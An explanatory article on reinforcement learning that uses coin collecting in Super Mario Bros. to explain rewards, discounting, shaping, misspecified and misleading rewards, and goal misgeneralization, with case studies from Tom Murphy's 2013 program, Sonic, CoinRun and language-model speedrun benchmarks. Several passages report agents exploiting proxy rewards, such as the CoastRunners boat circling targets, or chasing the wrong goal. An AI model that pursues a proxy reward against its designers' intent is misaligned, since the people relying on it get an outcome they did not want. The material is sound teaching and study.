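# Short-term reward and overall success in reinforcement learning: coins in Super Mario Bros., other games and human parallels

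## What is a reward, and how does it steer a learning agent?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, which are numbers that score its actions. Early rewards can lead the program away from overall success. *Deceptive Games* (Anderson, Stephenson and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a player who spends all the available time in *Super Mario Bros.* collecting coins and "will likely run out of time". It compares this to a person who chooses food for its fat and sugar and ends up worse nourished overall.

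Both examples were brief illustrations in a paper about other, purpose-built games. But the Mario example is useful for learning the terms of reinforcement learning, because nearly all of them correspond to something visible in a platform game.

### Agent, policy and reward

In *Super Mario Bros.* the player steers Mario from left to right through a level, over pits and past enemies, to a flagpole at the far end. There are coins to collect along the way, and a clock counts down. The player, here a program, is called the *agent*. At each step, which lasts a fraction of a second, the agent receives a description of the situation, such as the picture on the screen, and picks an action, such as running right, jumping or standing still. The game then produces a new situation and a number called the *reward*. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation. It can be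 a lookup table or a large neural network, and it can involve chance, so that the agent jumps at a certain spot, say, nine times out of ten.

Training changes the policy, but the agent never receives the right action. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) contrasts this with supervised learning, where every training example comes with the right answer. A reinforcement learner instead gets a score for the action it took, perhaps much later. Its behaviour also determines what it sees next, so an agent that always falls into the first pit gets no experience of anything beyond it.

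Researchers choose the reward, and they need not use the game's own score. PyPI's *Super Mario Bros. for OpenAI Gym*, a software package that lets learning programs play the game, calculates the reward from how far Mario has moved to the right since the last step, how much time has gone from the clock, and whether he has died. It gives no reward for coins. Farama Foundation's *MO-Supermario*, a variant of the same environment, outputs five separate numbers at each step, including +100 for collecting coins and −25 for dying. An ordinary agent needs a single number, so whoever trains one on this version has to decide how to combine the five. If they were simply added, the reward for one coin would more than offset the penalty for dying.

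### Return, discount factor and horizon

The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a whole run. Most algorithms shrink the later rewards before adding them up, using a *discount factor* γ (gamma) between 0 and 1. A reward t steps away counts γ to the power t of its face value:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here G is the return, r₀ is the reward for the present step, r₁ the reward for the next one, and so on. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99. An agent that reaches a final reward of 1 in 15 steps has a return of 0.86, and one that takes 17 steps has a return of 0.84, so the quicker route is slightly better. If γ is 0, only the immediate reward matters, and Murphy calls such an agent completely myopic. If γ is 1, all rewards count in full. This works for a level with a time limit, but in a task that never ends the sum could grow without bound.

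The *horizon* is how far ahead consequences still affect the agent's choices, and γ largely sets it. Murphy interprets 1 − γ as the chance that the run ends at the next step, so a run is expected to last about 1/(1 − γ) steps. That is 100 steps for γ = 0.99 and 20 steps for γ = 0.95, or two seconds if each step lasts a tenth of a second. The cut-off is gradual. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away still counts for 37% of its full value, and one 500 steps away counts for less than 1%.

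The discount factor γ can determine whether a nearby coin or a distant flag counts for more. Suppose a coin worth 1 is three steps away and the flag, worth 100, is 200 steps away. With γ = 0.99, the coin counts for 0.97 and the flag for about 13. With the same rewards but γ = 0.9, the coin counts for 0.73 and the flag for less than a ten-millionth.

The drawback of setting γ to 1 is that the agent then has no reason to hurry. Murphy shows this with a row of five squares, where the run ends at either end but only one end gives a reward, of 1. With γ = 1, stepping from the middle square towards the goal has the same value as stepping away, since an agent that steps away can turn round and still get there. With γ = 0.9, the direct step is worth 0.9 and the detour 0.73, so the agent has a reason to prefer the shorter route. A clock penalty also gives the agent a reason to hurry, by subtracting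 reward as time passes.

### How trial and error turns rewards into a policy

Many algorithms estimate *values*. The value of a situation is the return the agent can expect from then on, given how it behaves. Standing next to the flag has a high value even though the agent has received no reward yet, while standing on a ledge with one coin and no way off has a low value. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, explains that an effective agent chooses actions by *value*, which measures how well things will go in the long run, rather than by *reward*, which measures how well they go at the current step.

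The agent does not know the values at the start and has to learn them. The return has a convenient property here: the return from this step equals the reward now plus γ times the return from the next step. So after each step the agent can compare its old estimate for the situation it has just left with a slightly better-informed one, namely the reward it received plus γ times its estimate for the situation it has just entered. It then moves the old estimate part of the way towards the new figure. In symbols,

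V(s) ← V(s) + η[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

where s is the old situation, s′ the new one, V the estimated value and η (eta) a learning rate that sets how far to move. The name for this is temporal-difference learning.

Suppose an agent walks straight through the last three squares before the flag, A, B and C, each time. It gets a reward of 100 for touching the flag and nothing before that. In this example, γ is 0.9, η is 0.5, and all the estimates start at zero.

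| Estimates | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| After run 1 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| After run 2 | 0 | 22.5 | 75 |
| After run 3 | 10.1 | 45 | 87.5 |
| After many runs | 81 | 90 | 100 |

In this simplest version of the method, the value of the flag moves back one square per run, so in a level 200 steps long, the estimate for the starting square would not change until some 200 runs had been finished. Working out which earlier actions deserve the credit for a late reward, or the blame for a late penalty, is one of the central problems of the field. Anderson and colleagues call it credit allocation. The agent can instead wait until the run is over and update its estimate for every situation along the way with the return that actually followed. Credit then reaches the start after a single run, but the estimates are noisy because each return depends on everything that happened during that run. Other methods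 fall between these two.

To act on its estimates, the agent needs a value for each action in each situation. It can then pick the action with the highest value, which is called the *greedy* policy. Other algorithms also try to increase the return, but they adjust the policy directly, making actions more likely when high returns have followed them. The word "greedy" can mislead, because a policy that is greedy with respect to accurate long-run values is the best available, while one that is greedy with respect to the next reward can be terrible.

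The values are usually inaccurate, especially early on. Suppose the agent first discovers a coin above the starting point. The estimate for jumping there goes up, while the estimate for running right stays at zero because the agent has never run far enough to learn otherwise. A purely greedy agent would then go for the coin on every run. The agent therefore needs *exploration*, which means trying actions that do not currently look best to find out what they lead to. The usual crude method is to pick a random action with a small probability ε (epsilon) and the greedy one otherwise. *Reinforcement Learning in Super Mario Bros* (2026), a study of the game's opening level, starts with ε at 1, so that every action is random, and multiplies it by 0.999 after each run, down to a floor of 0.05 or 0.01 depending on the algorithm. At that rate, ε takes about 3,000 runs to fall to 0.05.

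### Reward, return and the designer's goal

People who discuss coin-collecting agents tend to confuse the reward at one step, the return over a run, and what the designer wanted. An example from Bista shows the difference between reward and return. A drone that provides wireless coverage is hovering above a dense cluster of users, and its battery is running low. Staying earns a high reward at this step. Leaving to recharge earns less now but avoids a dead battery and a failed mission, so the return may well be higher. A drone trained to maximize return should therefore learn to leave.

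The *designer's goal* is distinct from the reward and need not appear in the numbers at all. The reward hypothesis, a well-known conjecture, is that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of some reward. Murphy remarks that its truth depends on what one means by "goals and purposes". Even if the hypothesis is true, it implies only that a suitable reward exists, and somebody still has to write it down. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) allows for this by separating the designer, who holds the preferences, from the agent, which maximises the signal that the designer supplies. The agent can work correctly and still not do what the designer wants. If the designer wants Mario to finish the level but rewards only coins, the agent receives no signal about that goal.

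Standard training aims to maximize the return, which already includes future rewards, so saying that an agent "went for short-term reward" doesn't explain why it did. There are several possible reasons. The discount factor may be so low that the flag hardly counts. The agent may never have reached the flag, in which case its estimates don't reflect the reward for reaching it. Or the agent may plan by simulating the game forward and run out of computing time before the simulation reaches the end. Anderson and colleagues point out that if a player has full access to the rules and state of the game, unlimited computation would make deception impossible, because an exhaustive search over all action sequences would find the best one. That is right if "best" means best by the reward. But if the designer has set the coin rewards so that a run that never reaches the flag has the highest return, a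 perfect search will choose that run even though it considers the whole game.

### Why designers pay for coins at all

The obvious remedy is to reward the agent only for reaching the flag. This makes the reward *sparse*, meaning it is zero for almost every situation and action. The agent learns nothing from it until it succeeds by chance, which can take a very long time. If an agent has two buttons and must press the right one twenty times in a row to get past an obstacle, random pressing succeeds about once in a million tries, and a whole level contains many such obstacles. Anderson and colleagues cite *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with long gaps between actions and rewards, as very hard for every learning algorithm known in 2018. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, still counts sparse and delayed rewards among the central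 obstacles to efficient learning.

Designers add *shaping rewards*, which are extra rewards along the way that make learning easier. The 2026 study of the opening level of Super Mario Bros. is typical. The agent receives +100 for reaching the flagpole, −50 for dying, +0.5 for each step to the right and −0.1 for standing still. Later versions add +1 for breaking a brick, +3 for hitting a question block and +5 for stomping on an enemy. The step reward gives the agent something to learn from within its first second of play, but the agent might collect it and ignore the flag. To prevent this, the designers kept the step reward small. Crossing the level takes about 99 steps, so the step rewards add up to about 49.5, compared with +100 for the flag.

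Discounting makes the balance closer than those totals suggest. The study uses γ = 0.99, so at the start of the level the flag's reward of 100 is worth only about 37. The step rewards shrink less, to about 31.5, because many of them come early. The flag's two-to-one advantage therefore nearly disappears. This does no harm here, because running right also leads to the flag, but it would be more worrying with coins that lie off the route.

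Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto advise against this kind of reward. In their textbook, they argue that designers should use the reward to specify what they want the agent to achieve, not to give hints about how to achieve it. A chess program, for example, should be rewarded for winning, not for taking pieces or controlling the centre of the board. If it were rewarded for captures, it might find a way to make them even when doing so loses the game. They think hints belong elsewhere, for instance in the agent's initial policy or value estimates.

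This advice is easier to follow in chess, because every game ends in a result and a program that plays against an equal opponent gets a steady supply of both wins and losses to learn from. A beginner at *Super Mario Bros.*, however, can play thousands of runs without touching the flag. Sutton and Barto acknowledge this difficulty and say that designers usually try a reward, watch what the agent learns, adjust its values and try again.

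## How can collecting coins make Mario fail?

An invented level shows how collecting coins can make Mario fail. Mario has 100 steps before time runs out, and running straight to the flag takes 60. A patch of 20 coins lies next to the starting point. Each coin takes 5 steps to collect, earns a reward of 1, and brings Mario no closer to the flag. Touching the flag earns a reward of F and ends the run. The designer wants Mario to touch the flag before time runs out.

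An agent that finishes has 40 steps to spare, enough for 8 coins, so the best finishing plan earns 8 + F. An agent that stays at the patch collects all 20 coins, for a return of 20. Finishing therefore has the higher return only if F is more than 12, the number of coins the agent could have collected in the 60 steps the run takes.

### A flag that pays too little

If the designer sets F at 10, finishing earns at most 18 and collecting earns 20. An agent that collects coins until the clock runs out has found the best policy for this reward, and better training would only make it collect more reliably. The reward is *misspecified* because it gives the highest return to behaviour the designer does not want.

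This fault can stay hidden for a long time. An agent that has only learned to run right reaches the flag on every run and earns 10, so a designer watching it will think the reward is fine. The agent starts to fail when it gets better at earning reward and discovers the patch. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) found this pattern in experiments with flawed rewards. As the models grew larger, the reward they were trained on rose while the reward that expressed the real goal fell, sometimes suddenly. Longer training improved performance on the real goal at first and then worsened it.

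### A flag that pays enough

If F is 20, finishing earns 28 and collecting still earns 20, so the plan the designer prefers now earns more. But a player who always takes the next coin still runs out of time.

The mistake is taking the ninth coin. After eight coins, exactly 60 steps remain, and taking another coin, worth 1, puts the flag, worth 20, out of reach. Anderson and colleagues call this a greedy trap, in which taking a small early reward makes a larger later one unattainable. Limited planning doesn't necessarily prevent the mistake. A player who simulates 50 steps ahead from the patch compares ten coins with a run to the flag that earns nothing in that time, and so stays for the coins.

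A reward like this is *misleading*, or "deceptive" as the literature usually calls it, because success earns the highest return but the early rewards lead the agent away from it. In *Reward Inflation* (2026), for instance, the "deceptive-reward" test is a slippery grid with a goal worth 0.25 five moves from the start and a goal worth 1 fourteen moves away. Without slipping, the far goal would be worth more at any discount factor γ above about 0.86. The paper counts a run as trapped if the trained agent reaches the near goal more often than the far one in 1,000 test episodes.

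Training can lead an agent into the trap even when the agent does no planning. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analysed algorithms that adjust the policy directly in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. In their simplest case, training pushes each option up or down by its current probability times the gap between its reward and the agent's average reward. If the options are whole plans for the Mario level, a half-trained agent might collect coins until time runs out in 50% of its runs, finish in the best way in 0.1%, and get no reward in the rest. Its average reward is then about 10. Collecting is about 10 above that average, so it gets a push of 0.5 × 10 = 5. Finishing is about 18 above it but gets a push of only 0.001 × 18 = 0.018. Training therefore strengthens collecting about 280 times as much, even though finishing has the higher reward.

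Shang and colleagues proved that a mediocre option can delay learning in this way for an arbitrarily long time, even if the algorithm computes every update exactly. Rewarding the mediocre option less than it is really worth can therefore speed up learning, because it steers the agent away from that option.

The original remark about *Super Mario Bros.* doesn't include a value for the flag, so on its own it fits either fault. But Anderson and colleagues use it as an example of rewards that lower the player's *overall* reward when pursued in the short term, so they meant a misleading reward.

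### Does the discount factor belong to the goal?

None of these totals discount later rewards. With discounting, the first coin's reward is multiplied by γ⁵, and the reward for reaching the flag at the last moment is multiplied by γ¹⁰⁰. The table uses F = 20 except in the last column, which gives the flag reward above which finishing earns the higher total.

| γ | Eight coins, then the flag | Coins until time runs out | Flag must pay more than |
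|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 20 | 12 |
| 0.99 | 13.7 | 12.3 | 16.1 |
| 0.95 | 3.10 | 3.40 | 70.8 |

With a discount factor (γ) of 0.99, the flag's discounted value is 7.3, more than the 5.9 for the last twelve coins. At γ = 0.95, the flag is worth 0.12 and those coins 0.42, so never finishing the level earns more reward after discounting. The better choice changes at a γ of about 0.983.

Tessler and Mannor (2020), in *Reward Tweaking*, call such a switching point the critical discount factor. They rely on a 1962 result by David Blackwell, which guarantees that some γ is high enough for the best discounted policy to also be best for the plain total. In one of their examples, an agent on a grid receives a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches the goal, except in a puddle, where the reward is −0.5. The best possible total is −6.5. When γ is below a critical value of about 0.7, the best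 discounted policy keeps the agent in the puddle, for a total of −11.

Whether the failure at γ = 0.95 lies in the reward or in the agent depends on whether γ is part of what the designer wants. There is a reasonable argument that it is. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* shows that if a designer's preferences over possible histories satisfy five axioms, one can construct from them both a reward and a discount that may differ from one transition to another. On this account, a designer who cares less about late rewards expresses that through γ. Murphy interprets 1 − γ as the chance that the run ends at the next step, which also makes γ a fact about the task. If the game had a 5% chance of ending at each step, Mario would survive the 60 steps to the flag less than 5% of the time, and taking the coins would be sensible.

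In practice, though, researchers often choose γ to make training more stable. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says that γ should ideally come from the task, but that lowering it makes neural networks much more stable to train, even when the objective includes no discounting. Researchers then tend to score the agent without discounting. In *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, Castro (2025) points out that this is standard on Atari games, so the score measures a different objective from the one most agents optimize. Castro recommends reporting the training and evaluation values of γ separately.

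That recommendation settles the Mario case fairly well. The evaluation γ is 1, because the designer wants Mario to reach the flag before time runs out but doesn't care how early, and the level has a fixed clock instead of a random ending. A training γ of 0.95 is part of the learning method, so the failure it causes with F = 20 is the agent's short-sightedness. I would conclude the opposite for a task in which delay really made the outcome worse.

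More training cannot fix this short-sightedness, because an agent that maximizes the return perfectly at γ = 0.95 never finishes. The designer can raise γ, which brings its own practical difficulties, or raise the flag reward above 71. Tessler and Mannor proved more generally that, for any γ above 0, some altered reward makes the short-sighted agent maximize the undiscounted total of the original reward, although the altered reward may have to change over time.

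### Coins that never run out

If there is no clock and each coin reappears as soon as Mario collects it, collecting coins forever is worth about 19.4 at γ = 0.99. The reward for reaching a flag 60 steps away is discounted to 55% of its face value, so it must be more than about 35.5 to make finishing the better choice. The earlier flag reward of 20 is worth only 10.9. The same rewards that were only misleading with the clock are therefore misspecified without it, because collecting coins forever is worth more than finishing. The best-known real case is CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which an agent circled through reappearing targets instead of finishing the race.

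Looking further ahead makes the problem worse in this version. At γ = 0.999 the flag reward must exceed about 212, and without discounting the total coin reward is infinite, so no finite flag reward is large enough. A shorter horizon doesn't fix the old reward either, because when the flag is worth less than about 31, collecting coins gives a higher return at every γ.

The flag's reward has to be so large because touching the flag ends the run and forfeits all later coins. If the level restarted each time instead, the task would go on indefinitely. For such tasks, Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) recommend maximizing the average reward per step instead of a discounted sum in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*. Collecting coins averages 1/5 per step, and running straight to a flag with reward F averages F/60, so finishing gives the higher average once F exceeds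 12, the same threshold as in the level with the clock.

### Would an agent with unlimited foresight still fail?

These cases suggest a test for any failure of this kind, which is whether an ideal agent would fail too. The ideal agent knows the rules, sees the whole situation including the clock, and compares every possible plan by its return, using whatever discounting is part of the designer's goal. If it would still fail, the reward is misspecified and somebody has to change it. If it would succeed, the plan with the highest return is the right one, and the real agent fails because of its own limits. When the clock is running, the ideal agent fails if the reward for the flag is 10 and succeeds if it is 20.

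The test follows a distinction in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). A wrong objective leads to harmful results "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data", but an agent with a correct objective can still behave badly if it learns from too little data or its model is too limited.

Anderson and colleagues describe an exhaustive search that a misleading reward would not fool, because the search would find that taking the ninth coin means missing the flag. No real agent can search this way, because their games allow six actions per step, which makes more than 10⁷⁷ possible sequences over 100 steps. Real agents use shortcuts instead, and Anderson and colleagues argue that an agent with more sophisticated shortcuts can be *more* vulnerable to a game that violates the assumptions behind them.

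Computing power is also not enough if the agent has to learn the rules. AIXI is a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that weighs every computable hypothesis about its surroundings. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) showed that certain starting beliefs can keep AIXI in any loop that gives a nonzero expected reward. If AIXI believes strongly enough at the start that leaving the coins means zero reward for ever, it never leaves, and so never learns that the belief is false. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that adding suitable exploration can reduce the problem.

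Missing information can cause a similar failure in a much simpler agent. Suppose the 100-step clock and F = 20 stay the same, but the coins reappear and the agent has no memory and cannot see the clock. The patch now looks the same at every visit, so an agent following a fixed rule must either leave at once or stay forever, and it earns 20 either way. Leaving at random, with a chance of about 28% before each coin, raises the average only to about 21.5, compared with 28 for an agent that sees the clock. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) recommends including the remaining time in what the agent observes. This supplies the missing information, which changing the coin reward would not do.

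*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that one has to trace a failure to specification, learning, execution or their interaction before blaming the objective. In the Mario level, a first check is to compare the returns of different runs. If the failed run earned 20 and the best known finishing run earns 18, the reward is at fault. If the finishing run earns 28, the agent missed a better option, but the reward may still be at fault, because some other plan that never reaches the flag might earn 30.

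## What happened when programs played Super Mario Bros.?

In *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings*, Tom Murphy (2013) describes how a program playing the real game ran out of time on a ledge with some coins. This happened five years before Anderson and colleagues used *Super Mario Bros.* as an illustration. (This is not the Murphy whose textbook appears in the earlier sections.) The paper came out on 1 April at SIGBOVIK, a joke conference, with a disclaimer that the work was real.

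Tom Murphy's program plays inside an emulator, software that imitates the console and can save and restore the game at any moment. This lets the program try a sequence of button presses, rewind and try another. It does not use reinforcement learning and has no policy that improves over many runs, but like a reinforcement learner, it needs a number to maximise. It works out that number from a recording of a person playing.

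### Progress as memory values that go up

The console has 2,048 bytes of working memory, and games usually store values such as Mario's position, the score and the current level in fixed places. Tom Murphy recorded about 4,000 frames of his own play, a little over a minute, and assumed that winning means some of these values go up. But a single byte can fall even when the player makes progress, as the level number does when Mario moves from World 1-4 to World 2-1 and it drops from 4 to 1. The program therefore looks for ordered lists of bytes and compares them as if putting words in alphabetical order. It compares the world numbers first, and the level numbers only if the worlds are equal.

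Each list is one objective. Even good objectives sometimes fall, because Mario may have to step back to get round an obstacle. The program therefore builds many objectives from different slices of the recording and gives each a weight. To calculate the weight, it ranks every moment of the recording from 0 to 1 according to the objective. The weight is the rank at the end minus the rank at the start, or zero if that is negative. An objective that climbs steadily through the recording gets a weight close to 1.

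The first search method tried all 256 button combinations at every frame and kept the best. At most, Mario twitched in place, because one frame of input rarely changes anything that matters. The later version worked in chunks of ten frames and kept a set of 40 possible input sequences, called "futures", each between 50 and 800 frames long. In each round, it took the first ten frames of each future as a candidate move and tested every candidate followed by every future, about 1,600 combinations. It then chose the candidate with the best outcomes, dropped the worst futures and replaced some others with variants of the best one. An hour of computing produced about 16 seconds of play.

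### The ledge with four coins

This was enough for World 1-1. In World 1-2, Mario comes to a low overhang as enemies emerge from it, and above them is a ledge with four coins. Most early versions of the program jumped onto the ledge. The coins raised the score, which was part of many of the objectives, while the route below looked bad in the short term because of the enemies. But the ledge was a dead end, and Mario jumped against its wall until time ran out. Meanwhile, values such as a frame counter and the game's position in its music kept increasing, so even staying there registered as slight progress.

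Tom Murphy spent about six weekends and thousands of hours of computing time on this problem. He added backtracking, in which the program returned to a point several hundred frames earlier and tried to improve on the inputs since then. Some of the replacements were random and some left out button presses. Others swapped left with right, which he included specifically to try to get Mario to walk off the ledge, but this didn't work.

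While writing the paper, he found a bug in the weights. The code treated every objective as if it had started at zero, so the weight was the final rank. An objective that fell from 0.9 to 0.6 should have had no weight, but the code gave it a weight of 0.6. Before the correction, in a run with especially generous search settings, Mario took the coins, died when the clock ran out, lost all his lives, started over and reached the same place again. That used about a thousand hours of processor time. After the correction, Mario took the coins, jumped back down almost immediately and finished the level on the first attempt.

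Murphy concluded that simpler search might be good enough and that the objectives needed improvement. I think he was right about what to fix, although he had tried the corrected program on World 1-2 only about three times. Backtracking could hardly have helped while the weights were wrong, because the program used the same objectives to judge whether a replacement was better.

It is less clear whether the faulty objectives were misspecified or only misleading. Finishing the level raises the level number, so searching far enough ahead might have led Mario off the ledge even with the wrong weights, but nobody ran that search. The longest future covered about 13 seconds, so for most of Mario's time on the ledge, no future reached the moment when the clock ran out. The search looked no further ahead after the correction, but the objectives now rewarded leaving the ledge within the time it covered.

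In World 1-3, Mario immediately jumped into the first pit. Murphy thought this was probably the best future by the program's own measure, because dying set Mario back only one screen, the objectives did not include the number of lives, and the other futures were probably making little progress. He also suspected that this level needed more futures. A wider search might well have found a way across, but the program still would not have counted a lost life as a loss. In *Bubble Bobble*, another game he tried, the character wasted lives early on, apparently because dying was a quick way to return to a corner of the screen.

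His *Tetris* result is more like the coin example. Placing a piece earns a few points, so the program stacked pieces as fast as it could, without fitting them together, and never completed a line.

### Paying Mario to move right

Researchers who train agents on Mario have mostly avoided the coin problem by leaving coins out of the reward. The gym-super-mario-bros package simply adds up the three parts of the reward that the first section described:

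r = v + c + d

Here v is the movement to the right, c is the clock penalty and d is −15 if Mario dies and zero otherwise. The package then limits r to between −15 and 15. According to PyPI, this assumes that the aim of the game is to get as far right as possible, as fast as possible, without dying. Coins don't contribute to that aim, so the package leaves them out of the reward and reports their number separately, along with the score and whether Mario reached the flag.

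Without discounting, the movement rewards over one life add up to the distance between where Mario started and where he ended, because each step left cancels a step right. An agent therefore gains nothing by running back and forth, although it could if the reward came from coins that reappear. Reaching the flag adds no reward of its own, so the flag matters only because it is at the far right.

This reward can still fail when the way forward requires going back. Some training set-ups make going back impossible. DI-engine's *Gym-Super-Mario-Bros*, a guide to training on the package, includes a sample configuration with a discount factor γ of 0.99 and only two actions. Its example of a custom action set is "right" and "right and jump". An agent limited to those two actions could not turn round in a dead end, even if it had learned that it should.

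The Mario AI Championship tested programs on automatically generated levels in an open-source clone of Super Mario Bros. Togelius, Shaker and colleagues (2013) report in *The Mario AI Championship 2009–2012* that the competition scored programs by how far they got towards the goal on 40 levels. In 2009, Robin Baumgarten's entry cleared every level using A*, a standard search method that keeps extending the route it estimates will be shortest overall. None of the entries that relied on learning came close.

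The organisers then noticed that no program could handle a fork where one path was a dead end and Mario had to go back and take the other. They added such forks in 2010. All the entries based purely on search did worse, and none of the nine programs cleared every level. The winner, REALM, combined A* with higher-level rules that an evolutionary algorithm had produced in advance.

Togelius and colleagues point out that A* would find the right path with unlimited time, but in practice it times out. The score was therefore misleading rather than misspecified, because reaching the goal still earned the most. A program also could not tell in advance which path at a fork was right.

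### Sonic has to go backwards

Some levels in *Sonic the Hedgehog* require the player to go back. *Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018) introduced a benchmark of 58 levels from three Sonic games to test whether agents could use experience from some levels on others. The official reward increases as the agent moves right and decreases as it moves left, and it is scaled so that reaching the end of any level adds up to 9,000. Finishing also adds a bonus, which starts at 1,000 and falls to zero over 4,500 steps, or about five minutes.

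In the level Labyrinth Zone Act 2, for example, Sonic first runs right and earns reward, then has to go left and lose some of it, then goes right again through a stretch where the total is still below its earlier peak. An average player needs 20 to 30 seconds to get through the two stretches below the peak, or 300 to 450 steps at 15 steps per second. PPO, one of the benchmark's learning algorithms, used a discount factor of γ = 0.99, which reduces a reward 300 steps away to about 5% of its value and one 450 steps away to about 1%, while the loss from going left starts immediately. Discounting also shrinks the finishing bonus, and a footnote in the paper says agents may not be able to make use of it for that reason.

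Nichol and colleagues changed the reward when training their own agents. An agent earned reward only when it got further right than it had been before in that run. It was no longer penalized for going left, so Sonic, in the example above, could retreat without losing reward. The change improved performance considerably. They used it only for training, and the official scores still subtracted reward for going left.

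According to the paper, removing the penalty doesn't tell the agent when to turn back or where to go. The agent still has to discover that by exploration. The best learning agent, which had practised on the training levels, averaged 3,128 points on the test levels. Human players averaged 7,438 after two hours of practice on the training levels and up to an hour on each test level. Backtracking is only one of several things that make these levels hard, so it can't account for the whole gap.

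### CoinRun and the coin that moved

OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning* introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the agent starts at the left, avoids obstacles and enemies, and tries to reach a single coin at the end of the level. That coin is the only source of reward, so the agent gains nothing by stopping early.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agents learned to get there reliably. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level. They generally ignored the coin, even though it was the only thing that had ever earned them a reward.

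On the training levels, "get the coin" and "run to the end" lead to the same behaviour and the same return, so the reward did not favour learning one over the other. Langosco and colleagues call the result *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. They distinguish this from a misspecified reward, where the agent behaves badly but still scores well. The CoinRun agent also behaves badly, but it scores badly on the reward it was trained with. This case also differs from one with a misleading reward, because no early reward draws the agent away from the coin.

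An agent that runs to the end will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so its success rate can be misleading. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study, trained an agent on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end and then moved the coin. The agent got it in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The study suggests that the agent may have done slightly better simply because it was better at avoiding monsters, lava and places where it could get stuck.

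The value estimates in Langosco and colleagues' agent, which come from a "critic" that works alongside the policy, also favoured the wrong thing. Across 950 images from the game, the estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the end wall passable. The critic gave the highest value to standing just before the wall, but in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept going right, through the wall. Apparently, the policy had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to assign high value to the place where the coin used to be.

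More varied training levels mostly fixed this failure without any change to the reward. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced it, and more randomization reduced it further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the original result and found that agents trained with the coin at random positions in the last 20% of the level could later find it anywhere in the level.

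A designer who rewards the right thing therefore also has to check that the training levels distinguish it from other things the agent could learn. A Mario agent trained to reach a flag that is always at the far right could likewise learn only to move right, which does no harm as long as the flag stays there.

### How language models play Mario in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still train programs to play Mario with reinforcement learning, as in the 2026 study of the game's opening level. But many recent game-playing tests use language models, whose instructions can state the aim of the game. In these tests, researchers often use the score only to compare models, not as a reward to train them.

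*Orak* (2025), a benchmark of language models on video games, runs Mario through the gym-super-mario-bros package. The model receives the goal of the game, the sizes of the objects, advice about each action and a list of the objects on the screen with their coordinates. The score is the distance Mario covers before dying, as a percentage of the distance to the flag, so a run that ends in a pit just before the flag scores nearly as high as one that finishes. Coins and speed do not affect the score.

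*SpeedrunBench* (Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter measure, the number of frames a language-model agent needs to reach the goal. Its nine games include *Super Mario Bros.*, *Super Mario Land* and *SuperTux*, an open-source platform game in the same style. In one setting, the agent writes a complete list of button presses for the level, sees the result of playing it and revises the list, usually 200 times. If an attempt fails, the agent learns how far it got, so distance serves as feedback but not as the final measure.

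Starting from a working route could hold the agents back. On the first *SuperTux* level, five models that started from nothing found routes of 1,918 to 2,432 frames. When the same models started from a successful but slow route of 9,498 frames, they made small edits to it and ended with routes of 8,412 to 9,428 frames. No coins or other rewards encouraged them to keep the slow route, since the score always favoured a faster one.

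More trials solved this problem. When Fujinuma and colleagues let the agents test up to 200 candidates before each submission, DeepSeek-V4-Pro improved from the same slow route to a route that took 1,847 frames, within 7% of the human record. On the first level of *Super Mario Land*, GLM 5.2 came within 3% of the record after about 220,000 trials. Extra search had not got Mario off the ledge in 2013. It probably helped here because the frame count already ranked the better routes correctly, so the agents only had to find them.

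No agent in the main experiments matched a human record, and the best took more than twice as long on average. But GPT-5.6-sol was also given an already very good run through the whole of *Super Mario Bros.*, made with emulator tools in 2003 and lasting 18,834 frames, and found a way to finish three frames sooner.

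## Do agents fail in games built to mislead them?

A level of *Super Mario Bros.* contains enemies, pits and awkward jumps as well as coins, so it can be hard to tell why a program failed. Anderson and colleagues instead wrote small games that each centre on one temptation. The games run in the General Video Game AI framework (GVGAI), which had hosted yearly competitions since 2013 for programs playing unfamiliar games.

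Most of the tested programs came from those competitions. They plan their moves without training in advance. They have full information about the game, including a *forward model*, a simulator that gives the result of any action, but they get only about 40 milliseconds to choose each move. If one takes the worse option, the cause is how it searches in that time, not a lack of information.

### Greed, smoothness and generality

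DeceptiCoins is an almost pure greedy trap. The player starts between two paths, and both lead to an exit that wins the game. One path has coins close to the start, while the other has more coins further away. A wall closes behind the player on either path. As on the ledge in World 1-2, a few nearby coins can therefore decide the rest of the run for a program that looks only a few steps ahead.

A *smoothness trap* affects programs that try only some of the possible plans and concentrate on those similar to the best ones so far. This works well if good plans are usually similar to each other. In DeceptiZelda, a short, safe route leads to a key and a door worth one point each, while a longer route leads past moving enemies to a door worth 10. Most attempts at the long route end in death. A program that samples a few of them gets bad results and switches to other plans, although the best plan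 in the game is a version of the long route that it didn't try.

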